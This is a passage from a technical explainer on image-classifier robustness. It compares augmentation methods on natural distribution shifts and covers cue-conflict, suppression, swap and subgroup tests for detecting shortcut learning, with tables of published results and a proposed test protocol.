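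A corruption score can also predict natural robustness even when training on that corruption does little to improve natural robustness. Robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of up to 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2, depending on how the researchers had stored the corrupted images. But models trained on brightness changes had no substantial effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and even that helped only a little. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5, but one network trained on 300 million images scored −0.23. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on smaller portions of ImageNet, from a half to a thirty-second, which lowered accuracy but left the networks on the same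 line. This suggests that variety matters more than the number of images, although size might matter only in much larger collections.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes, produced a real counterpart to model B. On the worst-frame test, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set, but among 50-layer networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

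ImageNetV2 has a weakness as the main evidence against augmentation. People score about equally well on it and on the original ImageNet, but a later analysis found a statistical bias in how its creators selected the images. Hendrycks and colleagues, in the paper that introduced DeepAugment, report that correcting for this bias reduces the usual drop in model accuracy from 11–14 points to 3.6. If so, ImageNetV2 contains little shift for any method to overcome.

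### Artistic renditions, blurry photographs, storefronts and clothes

Hendrycks and colleagues had read an early version of the work by Taori and colleagues and set out to challenge it. They assembled four natural test sets:

- **Renditions.** ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other depictions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's own collectors had asked for photographs only.
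- **Blurry photographs.** The researchers searched Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry" and kept 1,000 images.
- **Storefronts.** A network learns to recognise 20 kinds of business from street photographs taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019. Each test set changes one thing: the year, the camera system or the country, which becomes France.
- **Clothing.** The training photographs show clothes at a medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back and without zoom. Each of eight test sets changes one of these conditions.

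Combining DeepAugment with AugMix cut a 50-layer network's error on the renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%. The next table shows how much the best augmentation changed the score on each data set, so positive numbers are improvements. Scores are accuracy, except for clothing, where an image can have several labels and the score is mean average precision, out of 100.

| Test set | Best augmentation | Change in ordinary score | Change in shifted score |
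| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renditions | DeepAugment with AugMix | −0.1 | +10.7 |
| Blurry photographs | DeepAugment with AugMix | −0.3 | +7.0 |
| Storefronts in France | AugMix | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Clothing, average of eight shifts | AugMix | +2.8 | +2.2 |

The blurry photographs are the most direct check on ImageNet-C's simulated blur. The same augmentation reduced the error on simulated blur by about 20 points, from 65% to 45%, and on real blur by about a third as many points. The methods ranked similarly on both, so simulated blur worked reasonably well for choosing between them.

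No augmentation method helped much with storefronts in France. The standard network's error was 27.2% in the country it was trained on and 56.7% in France. AugMix lowered the French error only to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1% and repainting the images in other styles raised it to 59.3%. Even without augmentation, changes of year and camera raised the error by at most 1.4 points. The researchers could see different architecture and shop design in the French photographs, but they saw no consistent sign of the year or the camera.

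The clothing scores improved somewhat, but so did the scores on ordinary photographs. A larger network without augmentation gained about as much as AugMix (2.0 points against 2.2). Random Erasure, which blanks out rectangles to imitate hidden objects, raised the score on heavily hidden clothes from 41.2 to 42.6. Repainting the photographs, which doesn't imitate hidden objects, raised it to 43.2.

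### Whether the two studies conflict

Taori and colleagues later added the renditions and the DeepAugment models to their tests. On the renditions, they found that combining DeepAugment with AugMix gave 10.2 points of effective robustness for the 50-layer network and 11.2 for a larger one. The first figure is close to the 10.7 points in the table because ordinary accuracy had hardly changed. The same models showed no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves found only a small gain, from 2.2% to 3.9%, on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier network had misclassified.

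The two groups disagree about how far to generalise. Taori and colleagues wrote that current methods gave little or no improvement on the natural shifts then available. Hendrycks and colleagues found natural shifts on which augmentation clearly helps, which refutes the stronger claim that it can't help on any. But their own results on storefront and clothing images fit Taori and colleagues' finding. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to renditions also depends on which models one includes. It was 0.35 across all the non-standard models, and 0.76 among models with a robustness method other than adversarial training.

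Another apparent contradiction comes from the choice of measure. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, report a correlation of 0.857 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, where Taori and colleagues found 0.24. Laugros and colleagues compared each model's raw drop in accuracy, without subtracting the drop its ordinary accuracy predicts, and included standard models among their 21. The models range from an 18-layer network to a far larger one pretrained on web images. Such networks can differ by more than ten points on ImageNet, though Laugros and colleagues consider the models' ordinary accuracies comparable. A more accurate network tends to lose less on both tests, which could produce a high correlation even if no training method had added robustness.

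Their advice on building corruption tests is still useful. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, such as blurs, colour distortions and spatial changes, according to whether training on one helped with another. Test sets that drew equally on all six groups had an average correlation of 0.748 with five natural test sets, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C. The improvement is modest, and the balanced sets correlated less well with ImageNetV2 than ImageNet-C did.

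### Which natural shifts augmentation helps with

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps when the shift lies in texture and local image statistics, meaning patterns among neighbouring pixels. A painting of a dog keeps the dog's outline but has the texture of a canvas, and a blurred photograph loses fine detail. AugMix and DeepAugment alter texture and fine detail, but they don't reproduce geographic differences, such as those between American and French pharmacies. This explanation fits the four data sets, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and the renditions differ from photographs in more than texture.

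Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, offer a broader test. They treat each image as the product of several attributes, such as shape, colour and hospital, one of which is the label. A shift changes how often the attributes occur and which ones occur together, while the way attributes produce an image stays the same. They trained more than 85,000 models, using 19 methods on six data sets, with three kinds of shift:

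- In a spurious correlation, the training data contain a shortcut that doesn't work in the test.
- In low-data drift, some values of the nuisance are rare in training.
- In an unseen data shift, some values are absent from training, as when a model meets a new hospital.

No method was best in every case. Pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent gains came from a learned augmentation, in which the CycleGAN network redraws an image with a different value of the nuisance attribute. To target the shortcut this way, the developer has to know the nuisance attribute and have labels for it. Standard augmentations helped when they varied an attribute that also varied in the data, but could hurt performance when they didn't.

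Knowing that a shift involves colour is not enough to choose the perturbation. Random colour changes were essential on two data sets of simple objects, where the task was to recognise something other than colour, but they reduced accuracy on tissue slides from different hospitals. Gao and colleagues got a large gain on such slides by varying only the dye colours.

Wiles and colleagues also tried RandAugment's operations one at a time on unseen data shifts, and none gave a strong gain on every data set. Inverting the colours helped on two sets of simple shapes and hurt on wildlife photographs. They then swapped the task on one of the shape data sets. The methods' scores had differed when models had to recognise shapes in unseen colours, but every method scored almost perfectly when models had to recognise colours on unseen shapes, so the difficulty of a shift depends on what the model has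 to recognise as well as on what changes.

These results support a more general version of the texture explanation, that augmentation helps when its perturbations resemble the way the data will vary in use. Texture is the kind of variation that ready-made perturbations happen to cover. The general version is less useful for prediction, since a developer often can't tell in advance whether a perturbation is close enough to the real variation. Wiles and colleagues also tested all the methods under somewhat favorable conditions, because they usually chose each model's settings using validation images distributed like the test images. A developer facing an unknown shift wouldn't have such images.

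### What later work adds

Most of the models in these studies are networks from the 2010s trained on ImageNet alone. Developers now often start from models trained on web images, which include many corrupted images and probably many drawings and paintings. For these models, the renditions may not be a shift. In an early example, pretraining on Instagram images cut one large network's error on the renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram is full of artistic renditions.

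Taori and colleagues fit the line β to models trained on data from the same source as the ordinary test images. For a model trained on web images, ImageNet comes from a different source than the training data, so the model's position relative to β reflects both its robustness and differences in training data. A fairer comparison would use models with the same starting point.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the scheme of Wiles and colleagues to shifts that occur together. Spurious correlation was much harder for models than the other kinds of shift, even harder than rare and unseen values combined. This comparison rests mainly on simple shapes and photographs of celebrities. Large models didn't make augmentation redundant, since some augmentations applied to networks pretrained on ImageNet outperformed them where there was no spurious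 correlation. The large models did well on data sets with controlled shifts but were often less effective on real-world ones.

#### D-GAP on field data

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, try to get the benefit of targeted edits without an expert to design them. Their method uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The strengths of the waves (the amplitude) carry much of the image's style, and their positions (the phase) carry much of its structure. For a labelled training image x₁ and an image x₂ from the place where the model will be used, the method works as follows:

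1. Measure how strongly the model's loss responds to the amplitude A at each frequency.
2. Turn these sensitivities into mixing weights D, with larger weights where the model is more sensitive.
3. Mix the amplitudes: A_mix = (1 − D)·A(x₁) + D·A(x₂).
4. Rebuild the image from A_mix and the phase of x₁.
5. Blend in some of the original pixels of both images to restore detail.

The method disturbs the frequencies the model relies on most, in case they come from the camera or hospital. The results below are macro F1 for wildlife and birdsong and accuracy for the other two tasks. The galaxy images come from different telescopes.

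| Data | Familiar sources, without and with D-GAP | New sources, without and with D-GAP | Best generic augmentation, new sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wildlife | 46.4 → 51.9 | 31.2 → 36.8 | 34.7 |
| Tissue slides | 92.3 → 98.6 | 91.4 → 96.4 | 92.2 |
| Birdsong | 73.1 → 75.4 | 30.1 → 40.7 | 35.1 |
| Galaxies | 93.6 → 95.3 | 54.3 → 83.4 | 74.1 |

Wang and colleagues don't fit β, but their table allows a rough comparison of the gains on new and familiar sources. On galaxies, the score rose by 29.1 points on the new source and only 1.7 on familiar ones, so better ordinary accuracy is very unlikely to explain the gain on the new source. Birdsong shows the same pattern less strongly. D-GAP may mainly have produced a better classifier for wildlife, where the two gains were almost equal, and for tissue slides, where the gain was larger at the familiar hospitals.

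D-GAP also has the advantage of mixing in unlabelled images from the target setting, which makes it a method of domain adaptation. Most augmentation methods don't use such images, including RandAugment, one of the generic methods in the comparison. Using them is reasonable when a hospital can supply unlabelled slides before it starts using the model, but D-GAP's scores don't show how the model would do at a hospital whose images played no part in training.

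The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the gains. If the sensitive frequencies are specific to the source, they should overlap more between different kinds of galaxy from one telescope than between galaxies of one kind from different telescopes. For the most sensitive 30% of frequencies, the overlap was only slightly higher in the first case (0.58) than in the second (0.55). Guiding the mixing by sensitivity beat the best fixed choice of frequencies on all four data sets, by 0.3 to 2.9 points. Each training step took about 3.7 times as long as in ordinary training.

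#### Medical images with altered contrast

In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested seven training methods on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound images. Their own method trains on adversarially altered images and adds AugMix's consistency term, which here compares the predictions for the original, an augmented copy and an adversarial copy. On X-rays, it was the only method that combined reliable predictions under the shift with strong resistance to adversarial changes. On ultrasound, it reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat.

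Martínez-Martínez and colleagues created their shift by changing the contrast of existing images, though the study describes it as a natural variation. They also applied contrast changes in training, both to their own method and to the other augmentation methods. The result therefore shows that models trained on altered contrast can handle altered contrast, but not whether a model would work at another hospital, where the scanner, the patients and the token on the scan may all differ. The researchers leave clinical validation to future work. They also cite a review of 516 studies of AI for medical images, fewer than 6% of which had tested a model on outside data.

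### Choosing a natural test set and reading the result

The choice of test set should start from where the model will be used. A classifier meant for France should be tested on photographs from France, and its scores on paintings or on ImageNetV2 are a poor substitute. The storefront data are a good example to follow because each test set changes one condition and keeps the others fixed. When the error doubled, the researchers knew that the change of country was responsible. ImageNet-R is harder to interpret because its renditions mix changes of style with large changes of shape and perspective. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images in which a shift grows gradually, was partly a response to this problem.

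The developer should also check three things before using a test set. People should have reviewed the labels, or labelling errors will look like a lack of robustness. The training data, including any used in pretraining, shouldn't already contain the shift. And the images shouldn't have been chosen because one particular model got them wrong. ImageNet-A was built this way, and networks slightly better than the one used to build it gained at least 8 points on it for each point they gained on ImageNet.

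With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the blurry photographs can't show whether AugMix or DeepAugment does better (54.4% and 54.2% error). Ten thousand photographs from France give a precise estimate for France but little information about Japan, so it is better to test several countries or hospitals and report each one. It is also better to report each severity, because *CNS-Bench* found that the ranking of models can change as a shift gets stronger, which a single average doesn't show.

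To get the line needed to calculate ρ with little compute, the developer can train several models without the augmentation, varying the network size and the fraction of the training data. Taori and colleagues found that models trained on fractions of ImageNet stayed on the line for ImageNetV2, although this needs checking for other shifts. The developer then plots the logits of the two accuracies, fits the line and compares the augmented model with it. Repeating the training a few times shows how much the result varies by chance.

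| ρ | τ | Likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly positive | Positive | The augmentation made the model more robust to this shift |
| Near zero | Positive | It made the model more accurate in general, which may still be reason to use it |
| Clearly positive | Negative | The model loses less between the two tests but is worse on the shifted data |
| Zero or negative | Negative | It did harm |

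Even the best of these outcomes doesn't show that the model relies on the right attributes. Suppose we test bird classifiers in a country where the birds look different but 95% of them still live in their usual habitat. Standard models do worse there because they partly use the birds' appearance, but the classifier that uses only the background still scores 95%. On the invented line, where the shift halves the odds of a correct answer, its expected score is 90.5%, so its effective robustness is +4.5 points. In a country where habitat doesn't predict the kind of bird, it scores 50%, and its effective robustness on the same line is −40.5 points.

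## Testing which attributes a model relies on

High accuracy on perturbed or shifted images shows that the attributes a model uses still predict the answer there, but it doesn't show which attributes those are. To identify them, a tester has to separate attributes that normally occur together. Testers commonly do this in four ways: they put two attributes in conflict within one image, suppress one of them, swap one for another, or compare subgroups of unedited images.

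Three hypothetical bird classifiers show how these tests can give conflicting results. The first uses only the bird, the second uses only the background, and the third uses the bird when it is clearly visible and the background otherwise.

| Test | Bird only | Background only | Bird, then background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict: answers that match the bird, not the background | 100% | 0% | 100% |
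| Background suppressed: accuracy | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Bird suppressed: accuracy | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Background swapped: answers that change | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Subgroup: accuracy on birds in the other habitat | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The third classifier gives the same results as the first on every test except the one that hides the bird. Its use of the background would affect its predictions when fog or reeds obscure the bird, so a tester who ran only the conflict test would be too confident in it.

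### Shape and texture in conflict

The best-known conflict test comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. The result is a score called shape bias:

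shape bias = answers matching the shape / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. A standard ResNet-50 had 22.1%, and three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

To change this preference, the researchers repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. They checked the edit with a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five answers included the right class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but only 10.0% of repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate under almost every distortion they tried except blur, although its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised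 that accuracy to 76.7%.

### How ordinary augmentation changes the preference

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the preference for texture to the training data and how developers augment it. Networks trained on conflict images learned to label them by shape at least as easily as by texture, so the architecture didn't prevent them from learning shape.

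Random cropping was part of the cause. The usual version keeps between 8% and 100% of a photograph's area, and a small crop of a cat contains plenty of fur but no complete outline. The table shows, in percentages, how a ResNet-50 trained in different ways classified the conflict images. The "Neither" column is 100 minus the sum of the first two.

| Training | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
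| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre crops | 16.3 | 41.1 | 42.6 | 28.4 | 70.7 |
| Random crops | 11.7 | 48.4 | 39.9 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Random crops, edge filter | 12.8 | 38.9 | 48.3 | 24.8 | 71.2 |
| Random crops, colour changes, blur, noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 44.4 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| The same, but larger crops, stronger augmentation, longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 38.4 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

Random cropping raised accuracy but made the network rely more on texture. Colour changes, blur and noise reduced that reliance. Augmentation can therefore change which attributes a network relies on, even when nobody chose it for that purpose.

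The edge filter shows a weakness of the score: shape bias can rise with little increase in answers matching the shape. The filter raised shape bias by 5.3 points, mostly because answers matching the texture fell by 9.5 points. Answers matching the shape rose by only 1.1 points, and the network gave more answers that matched neither. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same weakness with a hypothetical case in which a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

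A higher shape bias also doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise shapes better in other kinds of images. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.9% as Hermann and colleagues added colour changes, blur, noise and larger crops. Stronger augmentation and longer training then raised shape bias from 48.7% to 62.2%, but sketch accuracy fell to 30.5%.

They also found that a network's later layers contain more information about shape than its answers reflect. Some testers train a small classifier on a network's internal signals to see which attributes it can recover. If the classifier recovers an attribute, the information is present in the network, but the network may not be using it.

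### Problems with the conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of their conflict images are hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in them, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may have chosen the shape so often partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

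The measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" but the test allows only "cat" and "dog", the test records whichever of those two it ranks higher. Across many networks, Kim and colleagues found average accuracies of 4% for shape and 21% for texture with all ImageNet labels allowed, which corresponds to a shape bias of about 16%. With restricted labels, the same networks and images gave 20% for shape and 30% for texture, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%.

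Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images and scores the network on each image by how high it ranks the right class among all the labels. This measures how well the network recognises each attribute alone. But the test no longer combines conflicting shape and texture in one image, so it can't show which one the network follows when they conflict.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the original experiment:

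1. The texture images carried colours and pieces of outline as well as texture, so an answer that matched the "texture" may have come from something else.
2. Style transfer spread the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it. Networks that add up evidence from all over an image would favour the texture for that reason alone.
3. People answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

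They also distinguish preference from reliance. A network may follow texture when texture conflicts with another cue, because the texture is more prominent, yet still classify ordinary photographs well without it.

### Suppressing one attribute at a time

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues remove one attribute and see how much accuracy remains. They chose 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

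- **Global shape.** They cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- **Local shape.** They did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as a wheel or an ear.
- **Texture.** They applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- **Colour.** They converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second. They chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons, and could answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

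| | No global shape | No local shape | Less texture | No colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |
| MobileNetV3, a small network | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |

The standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when the images lost much of their texture, but only 28% when they lost local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture.

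The edits weren't equally strong, which weakens the first half of that conclusion. The researchers measured how much texture and shape remained after each edit, on scales where an unaltered image scores 1. With nearly the same settings as in the main test, the filter left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape. The 36-tile shuffle left all the texture and 0.18 of the shape. The figures of 80% and 28% therefore compare losing about half the texture with losing most of the shape, so they can't show which attribute matters more.

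The evidence better supports two narrower conclusions. The shuffled photographs kept all their texture, but the standard network failed on most of them, so texture alone isn't enough for most of its answers. But smoothing the texture reduced the network's accuracy by 20% and people's by only 2%, so the network depends on fine detail more than people do. These results are compatible with a preference for texture in conflict images.

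The standard network was also trained slightly differently from those in the original dispute. Its training crops kept at least 30% of each photograph, rather than at least 8%. Hermann and colleagues attributed the original result to the 8% minimum, and found that larger crops reduce the preference for texture.

#### What the grid lines do

Shuffling tiles also adds straight edges where the tiles meet, and a network might fail because of those edges. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only the grid lines from the shuffled image onto the unshuffled original.

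| Network | Grid | Accuracy kept, lines only | Accuracy kept, tiles shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, standard | 4 by 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 8 by 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 4 by 4 | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 8 by 8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 by 8 | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling did more damage than the lines in every case, so the lines don't explain the whole result, but they explain much of it. With the modern recipe and a 4-by-4 grid, the lines alone caused a 13-point drop and shuffling caused a 16-point drop. Without this control, a reader would attribute all 16 points to lost shape. The control isn't perfectly neutral, though, because the lines interrupt some real edges.

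#### What the modern recipe changed

The modern recipe raised accuracy on images without local shape from 28% to 62% of the original level, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from augmentation. The recipe added RandAugment, random erasing, CutMix and Mixup, which blends two images and their labels. It also trained for 600 passes through the data instead of 100, used a different optimiser and loss, and softened the training labels.

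CutMix plausibly contributes, because it trains a network to recognise objects from pasted patches. The four convolutional networks that the researchers list as trained with CutMix kept 44% to 65% of their accuracy without local shape, while the other four kept 22% to 42%. The networks differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence for an effect of CutMix. CutMix also creates an overlap between training and test, a problem that affects corruption benchmarks too, because pasted patches are somewhat like the shuffled tiles in the test. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between their edits and the training perturbations may have affected the results.

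### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained the same architecture on everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images, using only crops and flips as augmentation, and repeated the tests. On everyday photographs, removing local shape lowered accuracy the most, while smoothing the texture or removing colour had little effect. Medical classifiers depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Satellite classifiers depended most on texture, which makes sense for classes such as farmland and residential areas. They also lost accuracy without colour.

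A perturbation that is harmless on one kind of image can therefore remove most of the information a model uses on another. Random colour changes reduced accuracy on tissue slides, and they may also remove diagnostic information from skin or blood images. Strong blur could similarly remove useful information from satellite images.

A suppression test can show that a model uses an attribute, but not whether it should. When accuracy on the tissue slides falls without colour, the model was using colour, but that colour might come from diseased tissue or from one hospital's stain. Someone who knows the field has to decide whether the model should rely on it.

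### Swapping one attribute

A swap test changes one attribute of an input, keeps the rest and records whether the model's answer changes. It comes closest to the definition of reliance, provided the edit changes only that attribute.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, include a data set where this is possible. Each image shows a small red square on a plain background. The correct label depends on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness matched the label in 98% of the training images. Because these two brightness values describe everything that matters in an image, the researchers could generate every combination and map the network's answers, which depended almost entirely on the background.

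Real photographs lack such controls. Delzer and Bender used a generative model to alter photographs of faces just enough to change a classifier's answer. The classifier was supposed to detect smiles, but each photograph had a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. In one example, the generative model turned the mouth into a smile. In another, it left the mouth unchanged and made the watermark bolder, which showed that the classifier was relying on the watermark.

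Such a search can mislead. It may change the network's answer by adding noise too faint for a person to notice, which doesn't show whether the network relies on mouths or watermarks. The network may also rely on the watermark even if the search never alters it, because the search may have found an easier change first.

A bird pasted onto a new background has an unnatural outline and the wrong lighting, and either could change the model's answer even if the background doesn't. If the developer used the same cutting program for augmentation, the test could instead miss a reliance on backgrounds, because the model may have learned to ignore them only when it detects a pasted outline. The test should therefore use a different program or real photographs.

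Counting changed answers also misses small effects. If swapping the background lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 0.99 to 0.60, the answer stays the same even though the background mattered. Measuring the margin between the top two answers can reveal a shortcut too weak to change the answer on its own. Swap tests also work for text. Testers add a correct or an incorrect cue to a language model's prompt and compare the answers.

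### Comparing subgroups

Subgroup tests avoid artificial images. In *Better May Not Be Fairer*, Chiu, Chen and Ma labelled the background colour of all 20,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They sorted the images into seven colours and an "other" group, then calculated how much accuracy varied between the groups within each class. Zero variation would mean equal accuracy on every background.

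| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 spread | CIFAR-100 spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 95.2% | 2.24 | 12.24 |
| Mixup | 96.0% | 2.17 | 11.94 |
| Cutout, which blanks out a patch | 95.9% | 1.91 | 12.45 |
| CutMix | 96.2% | 1.91 | 12.62 |
| AutoAugment | 95.8% | 2.11 | 11.74 |
| FlowAug, one version | 96.2% | 1.65 | 11.55 |

Standard augmentation raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, but most of the spread remained, and a network pretrained on ImageNet still had large gaps in some classes. Chiu and colleagues propose FlowAug, which uses a generative model to separate an image's overall style from its content, then alters the style and rebuilds the image.

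Some of the gaps they interpret as reliance on background colour would appear even if colour had no effect. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, and splitting these into eight random groups would give a spread of roughly 1.6 to 1.8 at these accuracies. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, so the spread would be about 11. The real figures are somewhat higher in most rows, so gaps probably remain after augmentation, but chance could account for most of each number. Looking at the worst of the eight groups exaggerates the problem further, because the lowest of eight noisy scores tends to be low by chance.

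A real gap in accuracy between backgrounds could arise because the model relies on the background or because some backgrounds make the bird harder to see. A brown bird is harder to find against brown leaves, even for a model that uses only the bird. A swap test can help distinguish these explanations by putting the same bird on backgrounds of different colours but similar contrast with the bird.

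Subgroup tests are more informative when a known shortcut predicts the wrong label. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, test on images in which they reversed the shortcut's correlation with the label. One of their tasks is to detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. On the bird photographs, reversing the correlation would reduce the background-only classifier's accuracy from 95% to 5%. Müller and Berens also found differences in the networks' internal signals that didn't appear in the classification scores. Such differences can suggest where a shortcut remains available, but not that the network uses it.

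#### When there are only two examples

The birds that would expose a shortcut are, by definition, rare in the training data, and they are usually rare in the validation data too. To test how much this matters, Delzer and Bender built data sets of 1,000 images in which the shortcut worked 98% of the time. Each of the two minority groups, where the shortcut failed, had eight images for training and two for validation. The test sets were much larger, so the test results were reliable.

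| Task | Shortcut | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy, groups weighted equally | Worst-group test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | Watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Tumour or not | The hospital's colour cast | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |

The tumour classifier scored almost perfectly in validation but did little better than guessing on balanced data. The problem didn't show in training accuracy either, because in three of the four cases the network had memorised the minority images and scored 100% on them.

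Checking accuracy separately for each group is imprecise when a group has only two validation images, because the score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that gets both wrong could still have a true accuracy of up to about 78% on that group, at 95% confidence. The problem gets worse when a developer compares many models. A model that is right on 30% of a minority group has a 9% chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such models, if their errors were independent, the chance that at least one gets both right would be about 85%.

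Delzer and Bender observed this kind of failure when they tried to repair the classifiers. On one version of the hair-colour task, the correction scored best on the validation set when applied at the first layer of the network, but best on the test set when applied at the sixth. On images of ovarian follicles, the model chosen by validation score had 76.6% accuracy, while a nearly identical setting would have given 81.1%.

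Often nobody has labelled the groups, so the researchers tried to recover them with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which makes a heatmap of the pixels that influenced each answer and groups similar heatmaps. It worked well for the plain squares. For the tumour images, it sometimes grouped pictures by a black bar along the edge instead of the colour cast, and for hair colour it found the background instead of gender. The black bar and the background may be real, unplanned shortcuts, but the method didn't reliably find the known ones.

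### A test protocol with control edits

A developer who wants to know whether the bird classifier uses the background can combine the tests so that each covers a weakness of another.

1. **Name the attribute and decide whether it should matter.** The causal graph from the start of the project should settle this before anyone sees the results.
2. **Edit the same photographs in several ways.** One edit changes the suspected shortcut. Another is a control that should be irrelevant but leaves the same traces, such as cutting out the bird and pasting it back in place. A third changes the bird itself, to check sensitivity.
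3. **Have people check the edited images, as with the training perturbations.** If they can't identify the bird after a control edit, the edit isn't irrelevant.
4. **Try the test on a model known to use the shortcut.** The developer can train one on photographs in which the background always matches the bird. If the test doesn't expose that model, a good result for another model means little.
5. **Record changes in probability as well as changed answers.** Report the rate for each edit separately, since a ratio can hide a fall in both.
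6. **Hide the bird.** Accuracy well above chance on the remaining background reveals a fallback that the swaps may have missed.
7. **Check the result on unedited photographs of birds in the other habitat.** Set aside enough of them before training. With 400 photographs and a rate near 30%, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way.

The table shows invented results for two versions of the classifier, as the percentage of answers that change after each edit.

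| Edit | Should the answer change? | Without background augmentation | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird cut out and pasted back in place | No | 3% | 3% |
| Different background, same habitat | No | 8% | 7% |
| Different background, other habitat | No | 38% | 9% |
| Other kind of bird, same background | Yes | 60% | 88% |

The 38% alone would overstate how much the model uses habitat, because 8% of answers change with any new background. Changing the habitat adds 30 points over that control without the augmentation and 2 points with it. With the augmentation, the model also responds more often to a change of bird (last row), so it did not improve by ignoring every change.

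When these edits move a bird, they keep the lighting on it from the original photo. If that lighting differs between waterbirds and landbirds, a model could rely on it and still produce every figure in the last column.

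## When the perturbations cover only some of the shortcuts

Pasting the birds onto random backgrounds leaves any other shortcut in place, such as a photographer's watermark. Removing only one of two shortcuts makes the model less accurate on some images than removing neither.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars data set to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Each image shows a car in front of a city or country scene, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The task is to tell urban body types, such as sedans, from country ones, such as trucks. In the training images, the scene and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in about 90% of the images, and neither matches in 0.25%.

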